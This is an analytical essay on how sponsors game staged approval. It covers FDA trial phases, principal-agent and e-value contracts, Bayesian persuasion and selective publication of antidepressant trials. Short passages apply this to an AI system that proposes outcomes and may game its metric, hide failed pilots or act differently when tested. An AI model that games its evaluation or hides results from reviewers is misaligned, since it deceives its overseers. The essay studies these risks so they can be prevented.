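# How sponsors game staged approval, from drug companies to AI systems that propose outcomes

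## How staged approval works and who supplies the evidence

Staged approval lets something new into general use in steps. People first try it on a small scale, while it is still easy to withdraw, and a reviewer decides after each step whether it may go further. The best-known example is the approval of medicines, which in the United States is the job of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell 2024) describes the core of the system as the regulator's paired powers to make a firm test its product and to decide from the results whether the firm may sell it. Each power supports the other. The tests inform the regulator's decision, and companies follow its rules for trials because they cannot reach the market without passing.

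The sponsor is the firm that prepares and submits the application, whether or not it discovered the drug. It usually runs or pays for the trials behind the approval decision. This spares the public the cost of the research, but it also gives control of the evidence to the party with the most to gain from a good result.

### One drug, from first dose to pharmacy

Suppose a firm has a molecule that lowers blood pressure in animals. Before giving it to anyone in the United States, the firm files an application with FDA that contains the animal results and a protocol, the written plan for the first human trial. FDA can stop the trial at this point, and an ethics committee must also approve it.

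Phase I mainly tests safety. Researchers give rising doses to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, over several months, and watch how the body handles the drug and which side effects appear. These numbers are from UNC's *Summary of the clinical trial phases*. About 70% of drugs go on to phase II, according to FDA. In phase II, up to several hundred patients with high blood pressure take the drug for a few months to two years. Researchers look for signs that it works and choose a dose, but FDA considers these trials too small to show a benefit. About a third of the drugs in phase II go on to phase III, which is about 23 of every hundred that enter phase I.

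Phase III provides the main evidence. Between 300 and 3,000 patients take part for one to four years, and a trial meant to be the basis for approval is called a pivotal trial. Usually, a computer randomly assigns patients to the new drug or a comparator (a placebo or an existing treatment), and neither patients nor doctors know who is taking what. The protocol specifies the statistical analysis in advance, along with the primary endpoint, the one measurement that will decide success.

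The sponsor designs the trials in all of these phases, proposing the comparator, the dose, the kind of patient and the endpoint. FDA comments and asks sponsors to bring their plan for proving effectiveness to a meeting no later than the end of phase II. Doctors at hospitals and clinics treat the patients and send their records to a database controlled by the sponsor or a research company working for it.

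Reviewers work from the dossier, a huge file of trial reports, manufacturing data and proposed labelling. The FDA's statisticians can rerun analyses on individual patients' records, so they see far more than a doctor who reads the published article. But Carpenter and Ezell note that the regulator follows the trials on roughly the same timetable as the firm but with less precision, and that a sponsor may hold parts of the phase III records that the regulator lacks. To approve a drug, reviewers must find both that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

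Studies continue after approval, in what researchers call phase IV. The reviewer can ask for further trials, which may involve several thousand people, and can collect reports of harm, change the label or take the drug off the market. Sponsors are slower to produce evidence at this stage. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count by Moore and Furberg, who found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies five years after the drugs were approved in 2008.

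### Null products and the second trial

A null product, meaning a drug or proposal with no real benefit, can still pass a test. Suppose the blood-pressure drug does nothing, and 200 patients take it while another 200 take a placebo. Within three months, 100 patients in the placebo group reach a healthy blood pressure, and by luck 120 in the drug group do. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this favourable to the drug if the drug and the placebo were equally useless. Here it is about 0.022. The drug passes because this is below the common threshold of 0.025, which counts only gaps that favour the drug (statisticians who count gaps in both directions write the threshold as 0.05). This result is a false positive, and honest trials will produce one for about one null product in forty.

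The share of approved drugs that are worthless depends on how many worthless drugs enter the trials, as well as on the one-in-forty chance that each one passes. If 100 of 1,000 candidates work and a trial detects a working drug nine times in ten, it passes 90 good drugs and about 22 worthless ones, so about one success in five is false. If every drug must pass two independent trials, 81 good drugs get through and, on average, fewer than one worthless drug does.

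This arithmetic is the best argument for the usual demand for two positive trials, but it assumes that only chance can produce a false success. A design flaw can also produce one, and the sponsor can repeat that flaw in the next trial. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for industry, treats success in two trials of different design as potentially more persuasive than success in two identical ones, because the same unnoticed flaw is less likely to affect both.

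The two-trial standard dates from the 1960s. The law requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and FDA historically took this to mean two. In 1997 Congress let the agency accept one such trial plus supporting evidence from another source, called confirmatory evidence. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every novel drug that FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one, though many drugs had more. The share of studies with industry sponsors rose over the same period.

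In February 2026 FDA Commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, who headed the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced in a medical journal that what had been the exception would now be the default, "one adequate and well-controlled study, combined with confirmatory evidence" (as quoted by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group). They put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*, in European Pharmaceutical Review, also reports their argument that a poor comparator or a doubtful endpoint can mislead reviewers even after four trials. They are right about that, but it is a case for better trials and does not replace the protection against chance that a second trial provides. In the same article Deva Puranam, a former quality executive at the drug company Viatris, objected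 that under the new standard people could mistake outlier results for breakthroughs.

Both men had left the agency by the end of May. The draft guidance followed in June, and it does not make a single trial the default. It sets out two ways to succeed with one trial. A sponsor can pair an ordinary pivotal trial with strong confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Or it can run one highly persuasive trial, with an endpoint such as death or irreversible harm and very little missing data, and support it with early-phase results. FDA warns that the 0.025 threshold may be too lax for a single trial when there was little prior reason to expect the drug to work, as with the 1,000 candidates above.

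Lawyers disagree about how much the draft changes. One firm's commentary, Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance*, largely treats it as formalizing discretion that FDA's reviewers already used. Another, Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness*, suggests that FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial. A sponsor in 2026 can win approval on one pivotal trial, but the draft is not binding, so the sponsor has no official promise that one will be enough.

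Accelerated approval, a separate procedure introduced in 1992 for serious diseases, moves part of the proof to after the drug goes on sale. The reviewer accepts an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as tumour shrinkage in place of survival. The surrogate need only be reasonably likely to predict the real benefit, and the sponsor must then run a confirmatory trial. FDA still requires substantial evidence, so the sponsor must show convincingly that tumours shrink. Whether patients live longer remains unknown until the confirmatory trial produces results, so the soundness of the first decision depends on how well tumour shrinkage predicts survival.

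The closest equivalent to a phased trial outside medicine is the regulatory sandbox. A regulator lets a firm offer a new product to real customers for a limited time under close supervision, usually with a cap on the number of customers and sometimes with particular rules temporarily waived. At the end the firm applies for full permission, changes the product or stops. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened an early sandbox for financial technology in 2016, and the European Union's AI Act provides for sandboxes for AI systems. The evidence is generally less rigorous than in a drug trial. There may be no control group and no endpoint fixed in advance, which gives the firm more freedom to decide later what counts as success.

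### Staged approval for what an AI system proposes

One suggestion is to apply this structure to AI. When an AI system proposes a novel outcome, meaning an arrangement of some part of the world that nobody has tried, people would implement it on a small scale, assess the results and expand it only if it passes.

Suppose a region has forty hospitals with long waits in their emergency departments. An AI system, asked to shorten the waits, proposes a new schedule under which nurses send some patients home with a monitoring device and call them back if the readings worsen. Under staged approval, two hospitals would try the schedule for six weeks, and a reviewer would look at waiting times, deaths and return visits. If the results were good, ten hospitals would adopt the schedule for six months, and after another review all forty would.

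AI could be involved in staged approval in three ways, which are easy to confuse. In one, a company that sells the monitoring devices invents the schedule and uses an AI system to plan the pilot, analyse the data and draft the report. The company is the sponsor, like a drug firm, and the AI system is a tool that speeds up the company's work, including any dishonest work.

In another case, the product under review is the AI model itself. The sponsor is the laboratory that built the model. It tests whether the model gives dangerous medical advice and sends the results to a reviewer. As with drugs, the sponsor wants a good result. AI adds a new difficulty because a model, unlike a pill, might act differently when someone is testing it.

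The remaining case is the AI proposer, a system that both generates the outcome and shapes the evidence for it. It devises the schedule, picks the two pilot hospitals, chooses waiting time as the main measure and writes the account that the reviewer reads. No separate human sponsor supplies the evidence, and any training or instruction that pushes the system towards winning approval affects both the proposal and its evidence. Findings about a company with an AI assistant, or about a laboratory's safety tests, apply to this case only by analogy.

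The worry common to all three is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in the 1970s about statistical regularities that broke down once officials relied on them for control. Here it means that selecting for passing a test weakens the link between passing and being good. Suppose the reviewer measures waiting time from a patient's arrival to the first contact with a nurse. One schedule brings in more doctors, while another puts a nurse at the door to greet everybody, which cuts the measured wait to a minute but treats no one sooner. A short measured wait is a fair sign of a good department when planners pick a schedule for ordinary reasons, but a system that searches thousands of schedules for the shortest measured wait is likely to choose the one with the greeter.

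This can happen by luck, without any intent to deceive. If a sponsor tries ten ineffective products, each with a one-in-forty chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. How far the link weakens depends on how hard the sponsor searches and how many ways a product can pass without being good.

### How well the drug model fits frontier AI

Scholars have examined the analogy mainly for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, rather than for the outcomes they propose. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval works because of conditions that outsiders seldom notice. The regulated product is a molecule that doesn't change. The firms are known and not too numerous, and they can't easily test or sell a drug in secret. Reviewers also know most of what can go wrong. Liver damage, for example, has established measurements and probabilities.

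A frontier model meets few of these conditions. Users and other companies can retrain it or build it into new software, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product that needs fresh approval. An abandoned drug goes unused, but someone can steal a model that its developer never released, so the risk may begin before a reviewer would step in. The organisations that use a model often did not build it, and they may lack the access to test it properly.

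The tests themselves are weaker too. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, but they mostly look for harms that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also worry that training may teach advanced models to behave well during tests but not in use. They do not conclude that approval is impossible for AI, and expect better testing methods and experience with lighter forms of regulation to narrow some of the gaps.

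A hospital schedule would avoid some of these objections. It has a written protocol, a starting date and a list of sites, so a reviewer can say what is under trial and notice if it changes. Unimagined harms would still be hard to anticipate, because a novel arrangement has no record of past failures to consult. Oversight would also remain difficult. Carpenter and Ezell point out that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. No comparable workforce oversees AI developers, who have reasons to share little and may not document their internal tests at all, so a reviewer can judge only the tests that the sponsor chooses to show.

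## Formal models of a sponsor seeking approval

The earlier calculation of false positives used a fixed number of worthless candidates, 900 out of 1,000. In practice, sponsors choose which candidates to test, and they test worse ones when the test is easy and the prize is large. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the reviewer) depends on an agent (the sponsor) who knows more and wants something different. Models of this problem are simple enough to solve exactly, so they show which features of an approval system keep worthless products out and under what conditions those features work.

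### When a worthless product is worth testing

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) starts with a trial that costs $10 million. An effective drug passes it 80% of the time and an ineffective drug 5% of the time. The company knows whether its drug is effective, but the regulator does not.

Suppose a trial costs $10 million and approval brings in $100 million before subtracting that cost. A company with an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of approval, so it would bring in $5 million on average. That is $5 million less than the trial costs, so the company doesn't run the trial. A company with an effective drug would bring in $80 million on average, so it does. Every approved drug therefore works, even though the test has a 5% error rate.

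Now suppose approval brings in $1 billion. The same 5% chance is worth $50 million, so a company with an ineffective drug expects to gain $40 million by running the trial. If there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, then for every 21 drugs tested, one ineffective drug and 0.8 effective drugs pass on average. The trial is as accurate as before, but because of the larger payoff, about 56% of the approved drugs are ineffective.

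The general rule follows from the same sum. Write C for the cost of the trial, R for the profit from approval and p for the chance that a null product passes. A sponsor with a null product expects to gain p × R − C, so it has no reason to enter as long as

p × R ≤ C, or equivalently p ≤ C/R.

If a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $1 billion, then p, the chance that an ineffective drug passes, can be at most 1% if the trial is to deter companies that know their drugs don't work. If the regulator tightens the test so that only 0.5% of ineffective drugs pass, that chance is worth $5 million, less than the trial costs, and these companies stay out again.

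Bates and colleagues apply this rule to three simplified versions of FDA's procedures. The first requires a drug to succeed in two independent trials, and the second requires success in one trial at a stricter threshold. The third, which they describe as looser than FDA's typical behaviour, requires success in only one of two trials. They assume the trials cost $50 million in total under each procedure. The table shows what a company could expect to gain or lose by testing a placebo.

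| Rule for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Profit if approved: $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in both of two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| Success in one stricter trial | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The two-trial rule deters sponsors from seeking approval for placebos unless the profit exceeds $80 billion, which few drugs earn. The loosest rule stops deterring them at about $1 billion, an ordinary return for a successful drug. The FDA has occasionally approved a drug on the kind of evidence the loosest rule accepts. Bates and colleagues give the example of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that succeeded in only one of its two trials.

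Published estimates of phase III costs run from about $20 million for a single trial to around $300 million for a whole programme. The $50 million figure is deliberately low because a company that was bluffing would choose small, cheap trials. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) prove a version of this in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*. In their model the sponsor also chooses how many patients to enrol, and a sponsor whose product is worse than the existing treatment always picks the smallest number allowed, because extra patients cost money and make it more obvious that the product is inferior.

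The model leaves out other reasons a company has not to bluff. Patients might sue, insurers might refuse to pay for a drug with marginal evidence, and regulators might stop trusting the company. The model also assumes that the company knows its drug is useless, which companies seldom do. Bates and colleagues reply that companies have many abandoned drug candidates, and that a lax standard gives them a reason to put many of these through trials. They treat the rule as a minimum that any approval standard should meet. This seems right, because a company that merely doubts its drug has more reason to enter than one certain the drug is useless.

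A strict approval threshold can also deter companies from testing good drugs. Suppose an effective drug for a rare disease would earn $12 million if approved and has an 80% chance of passing a $10 million trial. The company expects to earn $9.6 million, less than the trial would cost, so it doesn't run the trial. Hossain and colleagues count failing to get such a drug tested as an error by the reviewer, along with approving bad drugs and rejecting good ones, and they show that fewer sponsors take part as the threshold gets stricter. When they fitted their model to approval data from three large drug categories, the usual threshold of 0.05 was about right for drugs with median revenue.

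The rule depends as much on the cost of evidence as on its quality. Suppose the two trials together cost $50,000 instead of $50 million, as they might if the product were a hospital schedule and the trials were short pilots. A placebo still has a 0.0625% chance of passing both. With a profit of $1 billion, that chance is worth $625,000, so the sponsor expects to gain $575,000 instead of losing about $49 million. To deter it, the reviewer would have to cut the chance of a false success to 0.005%.

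Reviewers could offset a thousandfold fall in the cost of evidence by asking for one or two more trials, provided that the trials were independent and the reviewers saw all of them. Each extra independent trial divides the chance of a false success by 40, so a third trial reduces it to one in 64,000.

Two other changes would be harder to offset. First, if the hospitals pay for the pilots and an AI proposer's training simply rewards it for winning approval, then C is zero for the proposer and no threshold above zero will deter it. Second, the endpoint may not measure what the reviewer cares about. The models assume that it does, so that a null product can pass only by luck. But for the schedule that cuts only the measured wait, by putting a nurse at the door, p is close to 100%, and repeating the trial does not lower it.

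### Failed trials that nobody sees

Bates and colleagues also assume that the sponsor takes no hidden action that affects the result. That assumption fails if the reviewer asks for two positive trials and the sponsor can run as many as it likes and submit only the successes.

A null product has a 2.5% chance of passing any one trial. If the sponsor runs ten trials, the chance that at least two succeed is about 2.5%, forty times the chance with two trials. With 100 trials, the chance rises to about 72%. In each case, the reviewer sees two positive trials and no negative ones.

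A patient sponsor would run one trial after another and stop at the second success. Each success takes 40 trials on average, so this takes 80. The bluff is profitable whenever approval is worth more than the cost of 80 trials, which is $2 million if each trial costs $25,000 and $2 billion if each costs $25 million. When the reviewer sees every trial, the $2 billion threshold rises to $80 billion.

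No drug company could conceal 78 failed phase III trials, which would involve many thousands of patients and take decades. A sponsor can much more easily hide a short pilot, a simulation or another analysis of existing data. Repeated analyses of the same data overlap, so 100 of them give a null product fewer chances to pass by luck than 100 separate trials would, but they also cost far less.

A single demanding trial resists this tactic better than two ordinary ones. Suppose the reviewer requires one $50 million trial with a threshold so strict that only one ineffective product in 1,600 passes, the same error rate as two ordinary trials. A sponsor relying on luck would need 1,600 attempts on average, costing $80 billion in total, so hiding the failures would gain it nothing. The two-trial rule is weaker here because the sponsor can pair two lucky results from a long series of trials. But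 it protects better against a flaw in a single trial's design, so the better choice depends on which risk worries the reviewer more.

The problem is much older than modern drug regulation. Ottaviani (2024), in *Some Economics of Clinical Trials*, quotes the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who wrote in 1843 that "unsuccessful tests usually leave no traces". Cournot concluded that someone who knows an experiment's result but not how many attempts it took cannot work out the chance that it was a fluke.

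### Rewards that grow with the evidence

A pass-or-fail rule gives the sponsor everything or nothing. Bates and colleagues propose a more general contract, in which the sponsor pays for a trial and receives a licence to earn up to an amount that depends on how strong the evidence is. The contract deters sponsors with null products if the licence would let them earn, on average, no more than they paid for the trial.

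The statistical tool for this is the e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is null. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the product being null. The sponsor can expect to profit from the bet if the product works but not if it is null, and a large payout is strong evidence that the product works.

Suppose half of patients with a disease recover without treatment. The sponsor starts with a score of 1, multiplying it by 1.4 each time a treated patient recovers and by 0.6 each time one does not. If the drug does nothing, the two outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the final score is an e-value.

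Suppose 60 patients take the drug. If it works well and 42 of them recover, the score is about 139. If it does nothing and 30 recover, the score is about 0.005. The licence is the trial's cost multiplied by the score, so for a $10 million trial, the first company could earn up to about $1.4 billion and the second up to about $50,000. A few sponsors with useless drugs would receive large licences by luck, but the average licence for a useless drug, over all possible results, would be $10 million, the same as the cost of the trial.

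Bates and colleagues prove that a contract deters null products only if the licence equals the cost of the trial multiplied by some e-value. The rule p × R ≤ C is a special case in which the e-value is R/C if the product passes and zero if it fails. They also prove that a reviewer who has no idea how many candidates are null should offer only such contracts. If nearly all the candidates were null, any contract that attracted them would do more harm than good, while one that deterred them would at worst do nothing.

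The reviewer can let the sponsor propose the e-value and check only that its average is at most 1 for a null product. Bates and colleagues show that a sponsor who wants the highest expected profit will choose an all-or-nothing bet with a false positive rate of exactly C/R. If the trial costs $10 million, a sponsor who expects to earn $1 billion from approval picks a 1% threshold, and one who expects to earn $50 million picks a 20% threshold. The reviewer doesn't need to know the size of the market. The looser threshold lets more effective drugs for small markets through, and a sponsor with a useless drug still can't expect to profit.

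The main practical obstacle is that the FDA does not control drug prices or profits, so it could not enforce such a licence under its present powers. A health authority testing a hospital schedule could enforce one more easily, because it could limit how many hospitals use the schedule.

E-values don't protect the reviewer against missing data. Suppose the useless drug is given to 20 patients and ten recover. The score is about 0.17, which is evidence against the drug. If the sponsor leaves out the ten patients who did not recover, the score becomes about 29. The guarantee applies to the score computed from all the patients in the trial, so the reviewer has to know who they were.

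### Contracts with several stages

Evidence about a drug arrives over years, and companies want to start selling before the last trial ends. But if a company checks an ordinary p-value after every patient and stops as soon as it falls below 0.025, a useless drug will pass far more than 2.5% of the time.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) develops contracts that allow for this. Their evidence score is an e-process, a running score whose average for a null product is at most 1 no matter when the sponsor decides to stop. The score in the example above is also an e-process. An earlier staged contract by Bates and colleagues fixes the maximum number of stages in advance.

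The reviewer announces several levels of evidence and promises a payment the first time the score reaches each one. The payment may be money or permission to earn it. Call a level a and its payment r. The contract deters null products if

the sum of r/a over all the levels ≤ the cost of entry.

This is because the score of a null product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. The gambler has at most a one in 100 chance of ever reaching $100. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop on reaching $100 and finish with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in fair games. Likewise, a null product reaches level a with probability at most 1/a, so the payment at that level is worth at most r/a to its sponsor.

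Suppose a company pays $10 million to enter, and the reviewer sets three stages.

| Evidence level (a) | What the company may do | Additional profit allowed (r) | Highest chance that a null product gets this far | Most that the payment is worth to its sponsor (r/a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Sell in one region | $20 million | 10% | $2 million |
| 100 | Sell nationally, with monitoring | $300 million | 1% | $3 million |
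| 1,000 | Sell without restrictions | $5 billion | 0.1% | $5 million |

The last column adds up to $10 million, so a company with a useless drug can at best break even on average. A company whose drug passes every stage can earn $5.32 billion. If the drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 70%, as in the earlier example, its score will typically reach the three levels after roughly 30, 60 and 90 patients.

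Suppose the reviewer is generous at the start and allows a profit of $50 million in the first region. The first payment is then worth up to $5 million to the sponsor of a null product, and the total rises to $13 million. Testing useless drugs may become profitable, even though the standard for full approval has not changed.

Early rewards therefore use more of the reviewer's allowance. A dollar of profit at level 2 uses 50 cents of it, while a dollar at level 1,000 uses a tenth of a cent. Chugg and colleagues compare two schedules with levels of 2, 4 and 8, one using 80% of the allowance at the first level and the other using 80% at the last. With an entry cost of $10 million, the first schedule could pay out $28 million in total and the second $70 million. The same applies to accelerated approval, since a company that sells a drug during the confirmatory trial collects much of its reward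 while the evidence is weak.

Chugg and colleagues assume that the sponsor pays a single entry fee and nothing for further data. Real companies pay for every additional patient, and the contract that Bates and colleagues describe handles this better. Chugg and colleagues also assume that the product stays the same. This is reasonable for a molecule but less so for a hospital schedule, which might be tested first in two well-run hospitals with experienced nurses and then change as it spreads. The reviewer would then credit the later version with the earlier version's results.

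### Persuasion without hiding anything

A sponsor can mislead a reviewer without hiding or inventing results. *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, describes a prosecutor who wants to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to convict only the guilty, and will convict if a defendant is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty.

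Without an investigation, the judge acquits all 100 defendants, because each has only a 30% chance of being guilty. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts 30. But the prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run, and must report the result truthfully. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each implicated defendant then has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions, and half of the people convicted are innocent.

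The judge knows how the investigation works and draws the correct inference from the result each time. Yet the investigation doesn't help the judge, who makes 30 mistakes in every 100 cases either way, acquitting 30 guilty people without it and convicting 30 innocent people with it.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that a sponsor can achieve the same result with ordinary trials by choosing when to stop. In the model, nobody knows at the start whether the product is good. The sponsor pays for research, everyone sees the results as they arrive, and the estimated probability that the product is good rises or falls with them. The sponsor gains from approval whether or not the product is good. The reviewer gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one, so there is some probability at which the reviewer breaks even. If approving a bad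 product does four times as much harm as approving a good one does good, that probability is 80%.

Suppose first that the sponsor decides when to apply, and the reviewer must then accept or reject the product without asking for more evidence. If research is free and delay costs nothing, the sponsor continues its research until the probability reaches 80%, then applies immediately. If early results are poor, it carries on in the hope that they improve, and gives up only when certain that the product is bad.

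If 300 of 1,000 products are good, the sponsors will win approval for all 300 and for 75 of the bad ones. Four in five approved products are good, exactly as the reviewer requires. But the harm from the 75 cancels the benefit from the 300, so the reviewer does no better than if it had rejected everything.

Now suppose the reviewer can commit to a standard before the research starts. Because research is free, the reviewer demands certainty. The sponsors continue their research until the truth is clear, and the reviewer approves the 300 good products and no others. Henry and Ottaviani find that the reviewer does just as well without committing, provided it can withhold a decision and ask for more evidence. So when research is free, the reviewer is protected as long as the sponsor can't force a decision at the moment that suits the sponsor best.

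The answer can reverse when research is expensive. The sponsor pays for all the research but receives only part of the benefit, so it gives up on some products that deserved more testing, and does so sooner when the standard is higher. A reviewer that can commit to a standard in advance should therefore set a more lenient one than it would choose after seeing the results. If research costs are high enough, society does better when the sponsor controls submission, even though some bad products get through. Society's gain includes the sponsor's profit as well as the benefit to patients, so someone who cares only about patients may not agree.

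If AI makes evidence cheaper, in this model it is better to have reviewers who can set a high standard and insist on it. But Henry and Ottaviani also show that when delay is harmful enough, sponsor control remains the better arrangement, even if research is free. An AI system can analyse a pilot in minutes, but patients must still wait six weeks for a six-week pilot to finish.

All of this assumes that the results are public. Henry and Ottaviani note that the outcomes would be the same if the sponsor saw the results first and could disclose them in a form the reviewer could check. The reviewer would also have to know how long the research had lasted, in order to tell whether any results were missing. Henry and Ottaviani also assume that the sponsor reports truthfully when it applies for approval.

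Cheaper trials could make staged approval either much more reliable or much less, depending on whether the reviewer has a complete record. If research is free, a reviewer who sees every result can demand certainty, but a sponsor that can hide its failures can repeat a trial until it has two successes.

### Results chosen from a larger sample

A sponsor may also choose which observations to collect or report. It might give the drug to the healthiest patients, or run a schedule in ten hospitals and report only the one with the best result. *Strategic Sample Selection*, a 2021 paper by Alfredo Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, shows that a reviewer who expects this selection and allows for it sometimes learns more from a selected result than from a random one. Ottaviani outlines the results in his lecture slides.

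Suppose a hospital's measured improvement equals the schedule's true effect plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point. The true effect is zero for a null schedule and one point for a good one. If the sponsor reports one hospital chosen at random, 2.5% of null schedules and about 17% of good ones pass a threshold of 1.96 points.

If the sponsor secretly reports the best of ten hospitals, 22% of null schedules pass the same threshold. If the reviewer knows there were ten, it can raise the threshold to about 2.80 points, so that only 2.5% of null schedules pass, as before, and about 30% of good ones do. The test has improved because the best of ten normal results varies less than a single result, which makes good schedules easier to tell from null ones.

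This depends on the shape of the noise. With exponential noise, which has a longer tail of very high results, the best of ten varies more than a single result, so selection makes the test worse. With Gumbel noise, selection raises every result by the same amount, so the test is just as good as without selection. A reviewer would need to know fairly well how results vary between hospitals before deciding that selection was harmless.

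The comparison is also with one random hospital, and a reviewer who could see all ten would do at least as well as one who saw only the best. Most importantly, the reviewer has to know that there were ten. If it believes there were only three, it will set the threshold too low and approve too many null schedules, which is the problem Cournot described in 1843.

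## Trial results in regulators' files compared with the published record

Failed drug trials, unlike the unsuccessful tests Cournot described, usually leave a trace because the regulator has a list of them. A company that wants to use a trial to support an application must register the trial with FDA and file the protocol in advance. When it applies for approval, it must report the results of the planned analysis and submit the raw data. The public can obtain FDA's reviews of approved drugs, so researchers can look for each trial listed there in the medical journals and see which are missing and which are reported more favorably.

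### Antidepressants in the files and in print

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA reviews of 12 antidepressants with the published trial results. Erick Turner had previously reviewed drugs for the FDA. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. To find the published versions, the team searched databases and reference lists, contacted the companies by phone or email, and finally sent certified letters. Few articles identified their primary endpoint, so the team used the first comparison with placebo in the results.

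FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and all but one of these appeared in journals as positive. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 never appeared in journals, 11 appeared as positive, and only 3 appeared with their real result. The journals therefore contained 51 of the trials, 48 of them presented as positive. The success rate was 94% in the journals and 51% in FDA's files.

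All 11 articles that presented a disappointing trial as positive highlighted a favourable result as if it were the main one. Nine left out the result for the planned primary endpoint, and two gave it less prominence.

The drugs also looked more effective in journals than in FDA's data. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over placebo in standard deviations, a scale on which 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The average effect was 0.31 in FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. FDA's figures for only the published trials give an average of 0.37. So the missing trials account for roughly 0.06 of the difference, and the way the articles presented the published ones accounts for about 0.04.

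Each of the 12 drugs beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials, so none was a null product on this evidence. They could not tell whether the gaps in the published record arose because companies had not submitted articles or because journals had rejected them. They also ignored articles that covered several trials, so they probably counted a few published trials as unpublished.

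*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive in FDA's judgement | 38 | 15 |
| Positive trials that journals reported accurately | 37 of 38 | 15 of 15 |
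| Other trials that journals reported accurately | 3 of 36 | 7 of 15 |
| Effect size in FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Of the eight newer trials without an accurate report, six were never published. The other two were failed trials of desvenlafaxine, which the company published only as a combined analysis with a positive result. It got that result by changing how it accounted for patients who dropped out. With the planned method, the combined effect would have been 0.10, which could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.27). The separate results of the two trials began on the fifth page of the results section. Specification search (trying many defensible analyses of the same data and reporting a chosen one) can produce articles like this.

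The inflation in effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. The remaining inflation disappears if one counts only the doses that the drug's label clearly recommends, but that is weak evidence that the journals had become reliable. The FDA decides which doses to recommend partly by which ones succeeded, so leaving out the other doses also leaves out many failures. A better sign of progress is that journals reported every trial accurately for the two newest drugs, both approved in 2013. By then companies faced lawsuits, bad publicity and new rules on public registration, and Turner and colleagues could not separate the effects of these pressures.

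### Who was misled

The antidepressant studies were possible only because FDA had the negative trials, which the doctors who prescribed the drugs did not have. The studies therefore don't show that drug companies fool regulators, although people often cite them as evidence of that.

The company behind vilazodone, a newer antidepressant, ran seven trials before approval. Two succeeded and five failed, but the company published only the two successes, so doctors saw no failed trials. The effect size was 0.28 in the published trials and averaged 0.16 across all the trials, excluding one failed trial because of its doses. FDA's reviewers saw all seven trials and still approved the drug.

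The reviewers may or may not have been right, but they had the information to decide. A drug with no effect would succeed in at least two of seven trials about 1.2% of the time, roughly 19 times as often as it would succeed in two out of two. A reviewer who knows about all seven trials can allow for this and look for a reason for the failures. Both successful trials used 40 mg a day, while three of the five failed ones tested nothing above 20 mg, so their doses may have been too low. The other two failed even though they included higher doses.

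The gaming found in these studies probably distorted prescriptions more than approvals. The findings also suggest that a sponsor can't easily mislead a reviewer by leaving out trials if the reviewer received the protocols before the trials began. This protection is limited because companies have sometimes withheld safety data from the regulator too, and it requires access like the FDA's. A health authority that received only an AI system's final report on a hospital schedule would be in the same position as doctors who saw only the published trials.

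### Signs of manipulation in registered results

Comparing files with articles takes a lot of work, and the two antidepressant studies cover only 16 drugs. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) uses 12,621 p-values, all for primary endpoints, from 4,977 phase II and phase III drug trials. The data come from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public American registry where sponsors enter their plans and results.

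Different kinds of gaming should produce different patterns in such a collection. If companies that get a p-value of 0.06 try other analyses until they get 0.049, results will pile up just below the 0.05 threshold. If companies instead leave failures unreported, the number of results will drop suddenly above 0.05 and stay low, with no pile-up just below it.

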